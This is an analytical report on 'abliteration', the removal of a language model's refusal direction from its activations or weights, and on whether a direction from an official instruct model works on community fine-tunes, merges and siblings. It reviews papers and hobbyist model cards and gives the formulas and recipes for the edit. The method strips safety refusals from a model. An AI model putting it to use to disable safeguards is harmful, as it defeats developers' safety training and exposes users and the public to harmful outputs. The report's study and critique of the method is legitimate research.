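# Applying one instruct model's refusal direction to community fine-tunes of the same family

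## What a refusal direction is and what removing it does

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in thirteen chat models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, depends largely on one direction in the model's internal activations, called the refusal direction. Removing this direction mostly stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

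Hobbyists took up the method the same year. As a shortcut, some take the refusal direction from a company's official chat model and remove it from a model that someone else built from the same family. Whether this works depends on how similar the two models still are internally, and models from the same family can differ.

### Models and their relatives

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them) for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, between 18 and 80 in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed.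 Researchers call this total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final value into probabilities for the next token.

Since everything enters the stream by addition, it makes sense to measure how much of an activation points in a given direction. For a unit vector r and an activation x, that amount is the dot product r·x. A common hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions, and before 2024 researchers had found candidate directions for concepts such as truth and sentiment.

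Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which only continues text. If its input is a question, it may well produce another question. It doesn't refuse harmful requests, because it hasn't learned to follow requests at all. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The resulting official chat version is called the instruct checkpoint, and the developer usually publishes it under a name that ends in "Instruct" or "Chat".

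Other people build derivatives of both. A fine-tune is a model trained further on someone's own data, such as medical questions or role-play, which changes the weights slightly throughout the model. An adapter does the same thing with fewer computing resources. The usual kind, LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The correction has low rank, meaning that it can change the matrix's output along only a few directions. Its maker can share it as a small separate file or add it permanently to W. A merge combines the weights of several related models without training, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, in the hope that the result keeps the strengths of each. A quantised copy is also a derivative, and stores the same weights at lower precision so that they fit on a smaller machine.

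Derivatives make up a good part of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that supervised fine-tunes account for 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, models with continued pretraining for another 16%, and quantised copies for 4%. Further pretraining on top of an already derived model accounts for 7%. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models without safety behaviour on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies. Those counts are probably a little rough, because they come from keyword searches whose results a language model then sorted. They include models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning as well as through an edit to a direction.

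### From two averages to one direction

Finding the direction takes prompts and no answers. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the last few tokens before the reply begins, where the model has read the whole request. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. Divided by its own length, the difference is the refusal direction:

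r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different version of this vector, so Llama 3 8B has at least 160. The researchers tested each candidate on a small held-out set of prompts and kept the one whose removal cut refusal the most, provided that adding it could cause refusal and that removing it hardly changed the model's response to harmless prompts. They excluded the last layers, where a direction might only block the words "I cannot". They also checked the result in Llama 3 8B, where the edited model still recites a refusal sentence word for word when a user asks for it. So r depends on the prompts, the layer, and a selection made inside one model, and applying it to another model carries over those choices.

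Ablation then removes whatever part of an activation lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

A made-up stream with two dimensions shows what this does. Say that harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 6) and harmless ones an average of (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and ablation gives

(5, 6) − 7.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24).

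For the harmless average, r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and ablation gives

(2, 2) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24).

Removing the direction makes the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts identical, so later layers can no longer use the gap between them to decide whether to refuse. In a real model, individual prompts vary around their averages and can still differ along thousands of other directions, so the model can still distinguish a question about chemistry from one about poetry.

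Ablation also moved the harmless average, because it sets the component along r to zero for every prompt, and harmless prompts didn't start at zero. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) lists this shift among the sources of collateral damage, and several later variants of the method exist mainly to reduce it.

One could instead subtract the whole difference vector (3, 4) from every activation. That moves the harmful average onto the harmless one, but it also moves the harmless average to (−1, −2), where harmless activations don't normally go. Arditi and colleagues saw the effect of this in real models. Subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did, but in Llama 3 8B it raised the prediction error on the model's own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213.

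### The same edit in the weights

Ablating activations means stepping in at every layer and every token while the model runs. There is a permanent alternative. Each contribution to the stream comes out of some weight matrix W, and the editor can change W so that it never writes anything along r:

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

If r = (0.6, 0.8), a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) turns the input (2, 1) into x = (4, 7) and writes it to the stream. Here r·x = 8, so ablating r from x leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Editing the matrix gives the same result. Since rᵀW = (3, 2), the edited matrix W' has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6), and it writes (−0.8, 0.6) directly from the same input.

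The residual stream is a sum, so if no term has a component along r, the total has none at any layer, which is also the result of ablation. This requires editing everything that writes to the stream: the token embeddings, the output matrices of attention and the MLP, and any bias terms. It also assumes that each matrix's output is added to the stream unchanged. Some newer architectures rescale the output first, and as Young points out, this reintroduces part of the ablated direction.

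The community calls the permanent version abliteration. Vauban's *Glossary*, part of a software tool's documentation, explains the word as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (June 2024) was an early article to use it, and credited its code to a notebook by a developer known as FailSpy, who had adapted the researchers' own. Academics now use the word too. Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* defines it as projecting weight matrices orthogonal to an extracted refusal direction, which is the operation in the formula above.

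### What the 2024 experiments found

The thirteen models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues extracted its own refusal direction, ablated it, and gave the model 100 harmful requests. They identified refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and used a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label each reply as safe or unsafe. Refusals fell in all thirteen models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

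Those last two figures don't quite match. An edited model can drop the apology and still not do what the user wanted. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. A reply can also open by declining and then give the requested help anyway. Keyword matching is therefore a poor guide to harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with the help requested, which is the measure that matters for safety. Young cites a comparison with human labels in which keyword matching reached an agreement of 0.37 and language models fine-tuned as judges reached about 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

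The researchers also added the difference vector to the activations at a single layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. This is important evidence that the direction controls refusal. Damage of almost any kind might stop a model from refusing, but it's hard to see how random damage would make a model turn down a request for a list of verbs as "illegal and unethical". A different kind of jailbreak provides some further support. Qwen 1.8B complies with a harmful request when a user appends a particular string of apparent gibberish, and that string suppresses the same direction, though this was only one string and one model.

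On a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 models' compliance depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but the same prompt only lowered the edited Qwen 7B's compliance from 79.2% to 75.5%. The researchers concluded that Llama 2 may respond more to system-level instructions. When comparing a parent model with its fine-tune, a difference in system prompts can therefore look like a difference in how well the edit worked.

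Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most other abilities. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the average drop was under 1%, usually too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell in all thirteen models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, probably because some of its questions are close to ones that models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited model gave reasons for a cover-up.

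The researchers estimated that the whole procedure costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike fine-tuning, the edit needs no examples of harmful answers.

They cautioned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They said their method of extracting the direction relied on several heuristics and was probably not the best one, and they offered the paper more as a proof that such a direction exists than as a study of how to find it. They considered all their measures of coherence flawed in some way. They also left open what the direction means. "Refusal direction" describes what the vector does when somebody adds or removes it, but the concept behind it could be "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name. The direction already responds to harmful prompts in base models, which don't refuse. Later studies give some support to that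 caution. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### The question about borrowed directions

In all of those experiments, the researchers took the direction from the same model they then edited. This report calls that an own direction, and one taken from another model in the family a borrowed direction. The formula can also be applied to a borrowed direction, because it only needs a vector with the right number of dimensions, and a fine-tune's residual stream normally has the same width as its parent's. The calculation runs normally even if r no longer means anything in the new model.

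In the two-dimensional example, if further training turned the fine-tune's own refusal direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.96, where 1 means identical. Removing the old direction from the new one would still leave (0.224, −0.168), a vector of length 0.28, so more than a quarter of the signal would remain. That may be too weak to trigger a refusal, or it may be all the later layers need. Finding out requires editing the model and testing it.

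The test needs the right comparisons, because removing a model's own refusal direction can also reduce its capabilities or leave some refusals in place. Labonne abliterated a merge from the Llama 3 8B family with a direction taken from the merge itself, and its scores dropped on every benchmark. Further training recovered most of the loss, except on GSM8K. Results also depend on the tool. Young had earlier run four tools on sixteen models in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), and the later paper describes the differences in capability between tools as large. Young also edited an older and a newer release from each of five pairs, using methods based on each model's own direction. The newer release kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one, depending on the pair and the method. So when a borrowed direction fails to remove a model's refusals,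 the cause may not be that the direction was borrowed.

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, so a fine-tune may refuse less than its parent before anyone edits it. A fair test therefore compares the fine-tune with the borrowed direction removed against both the unedited fine-tune and the fine-tune with its own direction removed. These comparisons show whether removing r, taken from the official instruct model, reduces refusal as much as removing the fine-tune's own direction does, and whether it damages anything else that would otherwise have stayed intact.

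## How models in one family are related

The relation between two models gives some idea of how well one's refusal direction will work on the other, even before anyone tests it. "Same family" can mean that one model is a compressed copy of the other, that both were trained from the same base model, or only that they share a brand name. How well the direction transfers depends on which weights a model started from and how far later training moved them.

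### Seven kinds of relative

The closest relative of an instruct checkpoint is its quantised copy, which has had no further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

A child is a model that someone fine-tuned from the instruct checkpoint, so it starts out with the developer's safety training. For example, *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) used public adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct in its experiments, each of which tunes the model for a single language task.

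A sibling of the official instruct model is separately trained to follow instructions, starting from the same base model. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, made Tulu 3 8B SFT from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, which Meta also used to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Merges can combine these relations. According to *QEFT* (2024), the developers of Stable-Platypus2 trained an adapter on Llama 2 and then added it to StableBeluga, another group's fine-tune of Llama 2.

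The next release's instruct model is often less closely related to its predecessor than its name suggests. Meta pretrained Llama 3 from scratch, so Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat come from different base models. A direction from one can still be applied to the other, because both have 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A developer can also publish a new instruct version of an old base model, which makes the new and old versions siblings, since both were fine-tuned from the same base.

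A pruned model keeps part of a larger model's weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced every layer of Llama 3.2 3B and 1B back to the layer of Llama 3.1 8B that it came from. Pruning can also narrow the residual stream. In the 3B model it is 3,072 numbers wide, so a direction from the wider 8B model does not fit.

A distilled model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Google trained Gemma 2 9B this way, with a larger model as the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it starts from its own random weights. But some models called distilled start from another model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B imitates DeepSeek's R1, but it started from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. For borrowing a refusal direction, it therefore counts as a sibling of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which started from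 the same weights, and as unrelated to R1.

It can take some work to find out how two models are related. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name their parent. The site hosted almost 3.3 million models in November 2026, 441,895 of them for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026). *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that the Instruct version has the most known links to other models among 143 models of the Qwen2.5 7B family. Children and merges of the chat model are therefore probably common. A model's weights also give clues to its relations. The method in *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares a model with its relatives and could tell a merge from the merged models' shared ancestor at least 95% of the time, but it can't identify which models were merged.

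### Why a direction can be carried over at all

A direction is a list of numbers, and it is only useful in another model if each position in the list means the same thing there. Training both models to predict text doesn't guarantee this.

Take a block that reads from the residual stream with a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function σ, and writes the result back with a matrix W_out. Now rotate the stream with an orthogonal matrix Q, which turns vectors without stretching them, and adjust both matrices to match:

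x̃ = Qx,  W̃_in = W_in Qᵀ,  W̃_out = Q W_out

As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Q cancels before the nonlinear step and returns at the output:

W̃_out σ(W̃_in x̃) = Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x)

The block's output is its original output rotated by Q. The rotated network computes exactly the same function as the original if the token embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix all use the same Q, a condition that *ARO* (2026) states explicitly.

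The symmetry also has to hold through normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its size, and *QuaRot* (2024) points out that a rotation leaves that size unchanged. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so the symmetry holds only after moving these numbers into the neighbouring weight matrices. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so the symmetry isn't exact for every rotation.

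In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful average was (5, 6), the harmless average was (2, 2), and the refusal direction r was (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the activations by a quarter turn moves the averages to (−6, 5) and (−2, 2), and the refusal direction to (−0.8, 0.6), which is at a right angle to the old r. Ablating the borrowed r then moves the averages to (−6.24, 4.68) and (−2.24, 1.68). They are exactly as far apart as before, so the edit shifts the activations slightly but leaves the whole refusal signal in place.

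Two independent training runs start from different random weights, so they have no reason to end up with the same rotation. The symmetry alone doesn't rule this out, since common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately and could favour some orientations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, that differed only in their random seed. A tool fitted to reconstruct one copy's activations did worse on another copy than guessing the average. With a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the tool worked almost as well on the other copy as on its own. By two measures, the rotations between copies looked random.

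McCann also moved difference-of-means vectors, the same kind as the refusal direction, between copies without correcting for the rotation, and they had the opposite of the intended effect. This is a little strange, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave a vector nearly at a right angle to the direction needed, so the vectors should have had almost no effect. The models are tiny by current standards, and McCann lists a replication above 10 billion parameters as the main open test.

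Derivatives, by contrast, start from weights whose coordinates pretraining has already settled. To rotate the residual stream, fine-tuning would have to change every matrix that touches it in a coordinated way, which the training objective does not reward. Zhu and colleagues provide good evidence that this doesn't happen. One of their tests matches each hidden unit in one model to the most similar unit in another and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. Across 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, their tests identified all 69 related pairs. These included Llemma, a mathematics model that started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

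The success of merging also suggests that fine-tunes keep their base model's coordinates. The adapter in Stable-Platypus2 contains matrices that read and write the residual stream in Llama 2's coordinates. It would have produced nonsense in StableBeluga if StableBeluga's coordinates had rotated away from Llama 2's. *QEFT* reports that the merged model was better than either of the models that went into it.

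There are two exceptions. First, McCann also reports rotations between successive checkpoints of a single training run, so the coordinates may keep rotating as pretraining continues, and a derivative with very long further training could move away from its parent. Second, some quantisation methods, including *QuaRot*, deliberately rotate the model to make its numbers easier to round. The rotated copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, but a direction from the original needs the same rotation before it will work on the copy.

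### What a sibling inherits

A refusal direction from one model can work in another only if the two share coordinates, but shared coordinates aren't enough. Sibling models, which are trained separately from the same base, have only pretraining in common, and they mostly learn to refuse afterward. A direction from one can control refusal in the other only if both learned to refuse in much the same way, perhaps because their later training built on something already present in the base model.

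Arditi and colleagues tested in an appendix whether base models already have the refusal direction. They ran four chat models and their base models on harmful and harmless instructions, and measured the cosine between each activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. The base models behaved much like the chat models, with a high cosine for harmful instructions and a low one for harmless ones. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction rather than building one from scratch. This shows that the direction is available to every model fine-tuned from the same base, but they didn't ablate anything in the base models, so it doesn't show that all of these fine-tunes will use the direction to refuse.

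Du, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted a refusal direction from a base model, removed it from the corresponding instruct model, and compared the effect with that of removing the instruct model's own direction. They used 100 harmful prompts and, like Arditi and colleagues, identified refusals by stock phrases.

| Instruct model | Refusals, unedited | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
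|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |

In Gemma and Llama, the base model's direction had very little effect. Du and colleagues also call the transfer in Qwen unsuccessful, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, where removing the base direction achieved 89% of the reduction in refusals that removing the model's own direction did. Their conclusion fits the opposite experiment better, in which they added each direction while the model read harmless prompts. Qwen's own direction raised refusals from 3% to 68%, while the base direction raised them only to 27%.

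The base direction in Qwen was good at stopping refusals but fairly poor at causing them. Qwen's base and chat models may share more of the refusal mechanism than Gemma's do. Or refusal in a model with only half a billion parameters may be so fragile that removing any of many directions would disrupt it. Removing a random direction would have been a useful control, but the researchers didn't include one. Keyword scoring adds to the doubt because it counts garbled answers as compliance. The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the result, because the researchers gave Qwen's base model its chat model's format and Gemma's base model a very similar one, yet the transfer failed in Gemma.

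The weak results for the other two models also need careful interpretation. Removing the base direction for Llama lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, even in the base model it came from. Base models refuse so rarely that they provide little evidence for selecting a good direction. Transfer from an instruct model to its base model may be easier. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which an instruct model's refusal direction worked in its base model.

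The two papers' findings about base models can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that a base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by (3, 10), and that the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). The base activations then differ by 3 along the chat direction, the kind of gap that Arditi and colleagues observed. But the base model's own direction has a cosine of only 0.29 with the chat direction, so removing the base direction from the chat model would leave 96% of the refusal signal. The chat model's refusal direction may be one part of a broader difference that the base model already had.

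Another experiment in the same paper indicates that Meta's post-training changed refusal but probably did not shift the coordinates. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction for whether a statement is true. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the direction from the base model flipped the model's true-or-false answers about as well as the instruct model's own. The two differed by at most 0.04 across six datasets, on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

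The researchers also tested two real siblings by removing Tulu 3 8B SFT's refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Refusals fell from 98% to 36%, about two thirds of the drop from removing Instruct's own direction. When they added the Tulu direction on harmless prompts, Instruct refused 98% of them. Two organisations trained the same base model to refuse, using different data, and the resulting directions are partly interchangeable. The base model's direction had almost no effect in Instruct, so what the siblings share seems to have emerged mostly in post-training.

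Hobbyists usually do the reverse, applying the official model's direction to a derivative. There is reason to think this would have worked less well here. Removing Tulu's direction from Tulu itself only lowered refusals from 99% to 79%, so the direction worked much better in the sibling model. Since most of Tulu's refusals remained even after its own direction was removed, it would be surprising if removing Meta's direction worked much better.

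### A comparison from outside safety

Refusal might be an unusual case, so evidence from another behaviour is useful. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained vectors that raise its scores on maths problems when added to the residual stream at each layer. They swapped these vectors among the base, instruct and maths versions of Qwen2.5, in two sizes, and between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A transfer score of 100% means another version's vectors helped as much as the model's own.

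Vectors from the base model gave the instruct model 94% of the gain in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 55% in Qwen2.5 7B and 74% in Llama. Vectors from the instruct model gave the base model 38%, 36% and 28%, respectively. The pattern was reversed for refusal, where the base model's direction transferred poorly. One plausible reason is that pretraining supplies most of the mathematical skill, while refusal depends more on later training.

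Vectors transferred less well between sibling models. Qwen's maths models come from the same base models as the instruct versions, through further pretraining on mathematical text. Instruct vectors gave the smaller maths model 21% of the gain and the larger one 5%. Maths vectors gave the smaller instruct model 31% of the gain and made the larger one slightly worse than it was without vectors.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves these directions. Judging by the raw scores, that seems slightly overstated. The 55% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is 55% of a gain of only 3 points. The 74% for Llama comes from a test in which the instruct model received the base model's prompt format and scored just 3.3 without vectors. With a format built on its usual chat markers, it scored 11.8 without vectors, 11.7 with the base model's vectors and 26.1 with its own. Much of the apparent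 transfer may therefore have come from the vectors helping the model handle an unfamiliar format. The researchers also trained these vectors to produce an effect and added them to the model, whereas abliteration removes a direction that the model already uses.

### Predictions for each relation

These results cover only some of the seven relations, so the following list is a prediction. It ranks the kinds of relative from most to least likely to respond to removing the official instruct model's refusal direction.

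1. In a quantised copy, the borrowed direction should work about as well as in the original, unless the quantisation method rotated the residual stream.
2. In a child with light fine-tuning, such as a small adapter for one task, it should come close to the child's own direction. It should become less reliable with longer training, and with training data that teach the model when to refuse.
3. In a merge, the result should depend on the ingredients. If they are all children of the instruct checkpoint, the merge should behave like a child, and the more siblings went into it, the more it should behave like a sibling.
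4. In a sibling, the direction should remove some refusals but leave clearly more than the sibling's own direction does, with large differences between models.
5. In a pruned model that lost layers but kept the full width of the stream, the direction may still work, probably less well than in a lightly tuned child. In a narrower model it doesn't fit at all, and cutting it down to the surviving coordinates would be a gamble.
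6. In the next release's instruct model, it should work as in a sibling if the developer reused the old base model. If the developer pretrained a new one, it should do no better than a random direction.
7. In a distilled model that started from its own random weights, it should also do no better than a random direction, even if the model's refusals match its teacher's word for word.

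## What community developers tried, and how far their reports can be trusted

Hobbyists began transferring refusal edits from one Llama model to another in 2024, before Du and colleagues published their measurements. They described the results on model cards, the pages that accompany models on Hugging Face. The cards explain how the developers made each model but contain very little evidence that the edits worked.

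### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months after Llama 3. FailSpy, the developer whose notebook Labonne had credited, had published an abliterated copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. According to the model card *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated_via_adapter*, a developer known as grimjim computed the difference between that copy and the original, stored it as an adapter, and added the adapter to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This avoided extracting a refusal direction from the new model.

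The developer grimjim wrote that the result "appears to work" and that this implies "significant feature commonality" between the two releases. The model card gives no refusal rate and describes no test, so the only evidence that the result works is grimjim's word.

The second half has some independent support. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the weight changes from Meta's post-training of Llama 3 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the base model's score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On GSM8K, it rose from 56.6 to 79.8, compared with 86.5 for Meta's version. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) reports a similar result for a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average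 performance. Like the success of Stable-Platypus2, these results suggest that the two models share coordinates.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues did almost the same thing as the hobbyist, but with a language instead of refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on Turkish, computed the difference from the original, and added it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3's score. For Malagasy it rose from 27.6 to 32.3. For Sinhala it fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3, but Llama 3.1 already scored higher there than the fine-tuned Llama 3.

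So an edit made in Llama 3 could plausibly keep its effect in Llama 3.1. But these tests measured knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The experiments on Qwen and Llama in the previous section suggest that refusal can transfer quite differently from mathematical skill.

Lin and colleagues also found that a shared training run isn't enough for weight differences to transfer well. They fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, on the same mathematics data, then swapped the resulting weight differences between checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly more than the last checkpoint's own fine-tuning achieved. Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint lowered it to 19.6. They conclude that the two models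 must be close in weight space, with no region of poor performance on the straight line between them. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appear to be close enough, at least for the abilities measured so far.

### Nemotron is a child and Hermes 3 is a sibling

Developers soon applied the recipe to larger models. Labonne, who publishes models as mlabonne, used it on Hermes 3, a chat model from Nous Research. In the model card, *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B-lorablated*, Labonne credits grimjim's recipe, calls the technique "lorablation", and mentions a smaller version with 8 billion parameters. Hobbyists also applied the recipe to Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B. Both models have "Llama 3.1" and "70B" in their names, but they are related to Meta's official chat model in different ways.

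Nvidia made Nemotron by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further with reinforcement learning, as described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). A second model, fitted to about 6,800 human comparisons between pairs of answers, scored each reply, and the training penalized Nemotron for moving far from the original model. The researchers state that the data contain no unsafe content. Nemotron's refusal behavior therefore came from Meta's training, and little in Nvidia's training would have changed it.

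Hermes 3 is a sibling of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) write that they started from the Llama 3.1 base models, and their tables list Meta's chat versions separately as "Instruct". They trained on about 390 million tokens, with refusals removed because they wanted a model that follows instructions exactly and neutrally. In their view, guardrails belong in the system around a model.

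Hermes 3 still refuses some requests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on its own chat models, lists scores on WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark where higher is safer, of 66.6 for Hermes 3 70B, 81.3 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 84.9 for Nemotron. Hermes 3's remaining refusals may come from examples the filter missed, or the base model may have learned to refuse from chatbot replies in its pretraining text. Either way, Hermes 3 didn't go through Meta's safety training, so there is less reason to expect Meta's refusal direction to control refusals in Hermes 3 than in Nemotron.

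### Moving a direction and moving a weight difference

The word "transfer" covers two different edits here. One is the edit described so far, which projects the borrowed direction r out of the recipient's own weights:

W' = W_recipient − r(rᵀW_recipient)

This leaves nothing along r, whatever the recipient's training has done to the matrix.

The adapter recipe moves a weight difference instead. Abliterating the source changes its matrix by −r(rᵀW_source). That change has rank one, so even a very small adapter can hold it exactly. Adding it to the recipient gives

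W' = W_recipient − r(rᵀW_source)

which subtracts what the source wrote along r. The recipient may write more or less than that, and the difference stays in the matrix:

r(rᵀ(W_recipient − W_source))

The matrix from the first section shows the size of the effect. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the source's matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its output for the input (2, 1) has a component of 8 along r. If fine-tuning has changed the rows to (1.5, 2) and (3, 1.5) in the recipient, the output for the same input is (5, 7.5), which has a component of 9 along r. Projecting r out of the recipient's own weights changes the output to (−0.4, 0.3), which has no component along r. Adding the source's weight difference instead gives (0.2, 1.1), which still has a component of 1 along r.

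If the recipient had written only 6 along r, the adapter would have pushed that value to −2. The edit would then have steered the model away from refusal as well as removing the direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the whole difference vector and found that this kind of edit can suppress refusal but also disturb ordinary replies.

For a child such as Nemotron, W_recipient − W_source is just the change that Nvidia's training made, so the two edits should be nearly the same. For a sibling, both matrices are the base model's matrix plus a change from later training, and the base model cancels:

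W_recipient − W_source = Δ_Hermes − Δ_Meta

The adapter therefore leaves in place anything that Nous Research's training added along r. It also subtracts what Meta's post-training added along r, although Hermes 3 never contained it. These changes are usually small compared with the weights, so the adapter should still remove most of what Hermes 3 writes along r. But refusal depends heavily on later training, so the remainder may include the part that matters for refusal. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the base models also differ, which adds a third term to the remainder.

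This limits what anyone can infer from the adapter recipe. The recipe may fail even when r is the right direction for the recipient, because it may leave too much of r in place. If it succeeds, it could have removed a direction the two models share, or it could have pushed the component along r past zero.

There is a further puzzle in the Hermes 3 case. According to mlabonne's card, the adapter came from comparing the original Llama 3 70B Instruct with an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Taken literally, the difference is

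(W_3.1 − W_3) − r(rᵀW_3.1)

and includes everything that Meta changed between the two releases. A low-rank adapter can keep only the largest parts of that mixture, and the refusal edit might not be among them. This may well be a slip, because the adapter's name mentions only Llama 3.1. If it isn't, part of what changed in Hermes 3 was Meta's own update.

### The evidence on the cards

For Hermes 3, mlabonne shows one example, a screenshot in which the original model refuses a question described in the model card as legitimate and the edited model answers it. The comparison with the original makes this slightly better than no evidence. But Teknium and colleagues describe Hermes 3 as highly sensitive to its system prompt, so the original model might answer the same question with a different prompt.

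The card also lists scores from a public leaderboard of general abilities. These don't measure refusal, and they are hard to interpret without the original model's scores from the same leaderboard. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge with up to ten options per question, the edited model scored 41.37 after the leaderboard rescaled its results so that random guessing scores zero. Before rescaling, that is about 47.2% correct answers. Nous Research reported 47.24% for the original, so the edit seems to have done no harm there. On IFEval, the edited model scored 71.44 and the original 81.21, but the two scores come from different implementations of the test. The drop could be damage from the edit, a difference in scoring, or both.

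Other developers report refusal rates from their own tests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions an edited copy of GLM-5.3 whose creator claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Such figures can be hard to reproduce. The model card for an edited Qwen3.8 27B reported no refusals on 100 prompts. When Young ran the same tool twice with the same defaults for *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the edited models refused 59 and 63 of those prompts.

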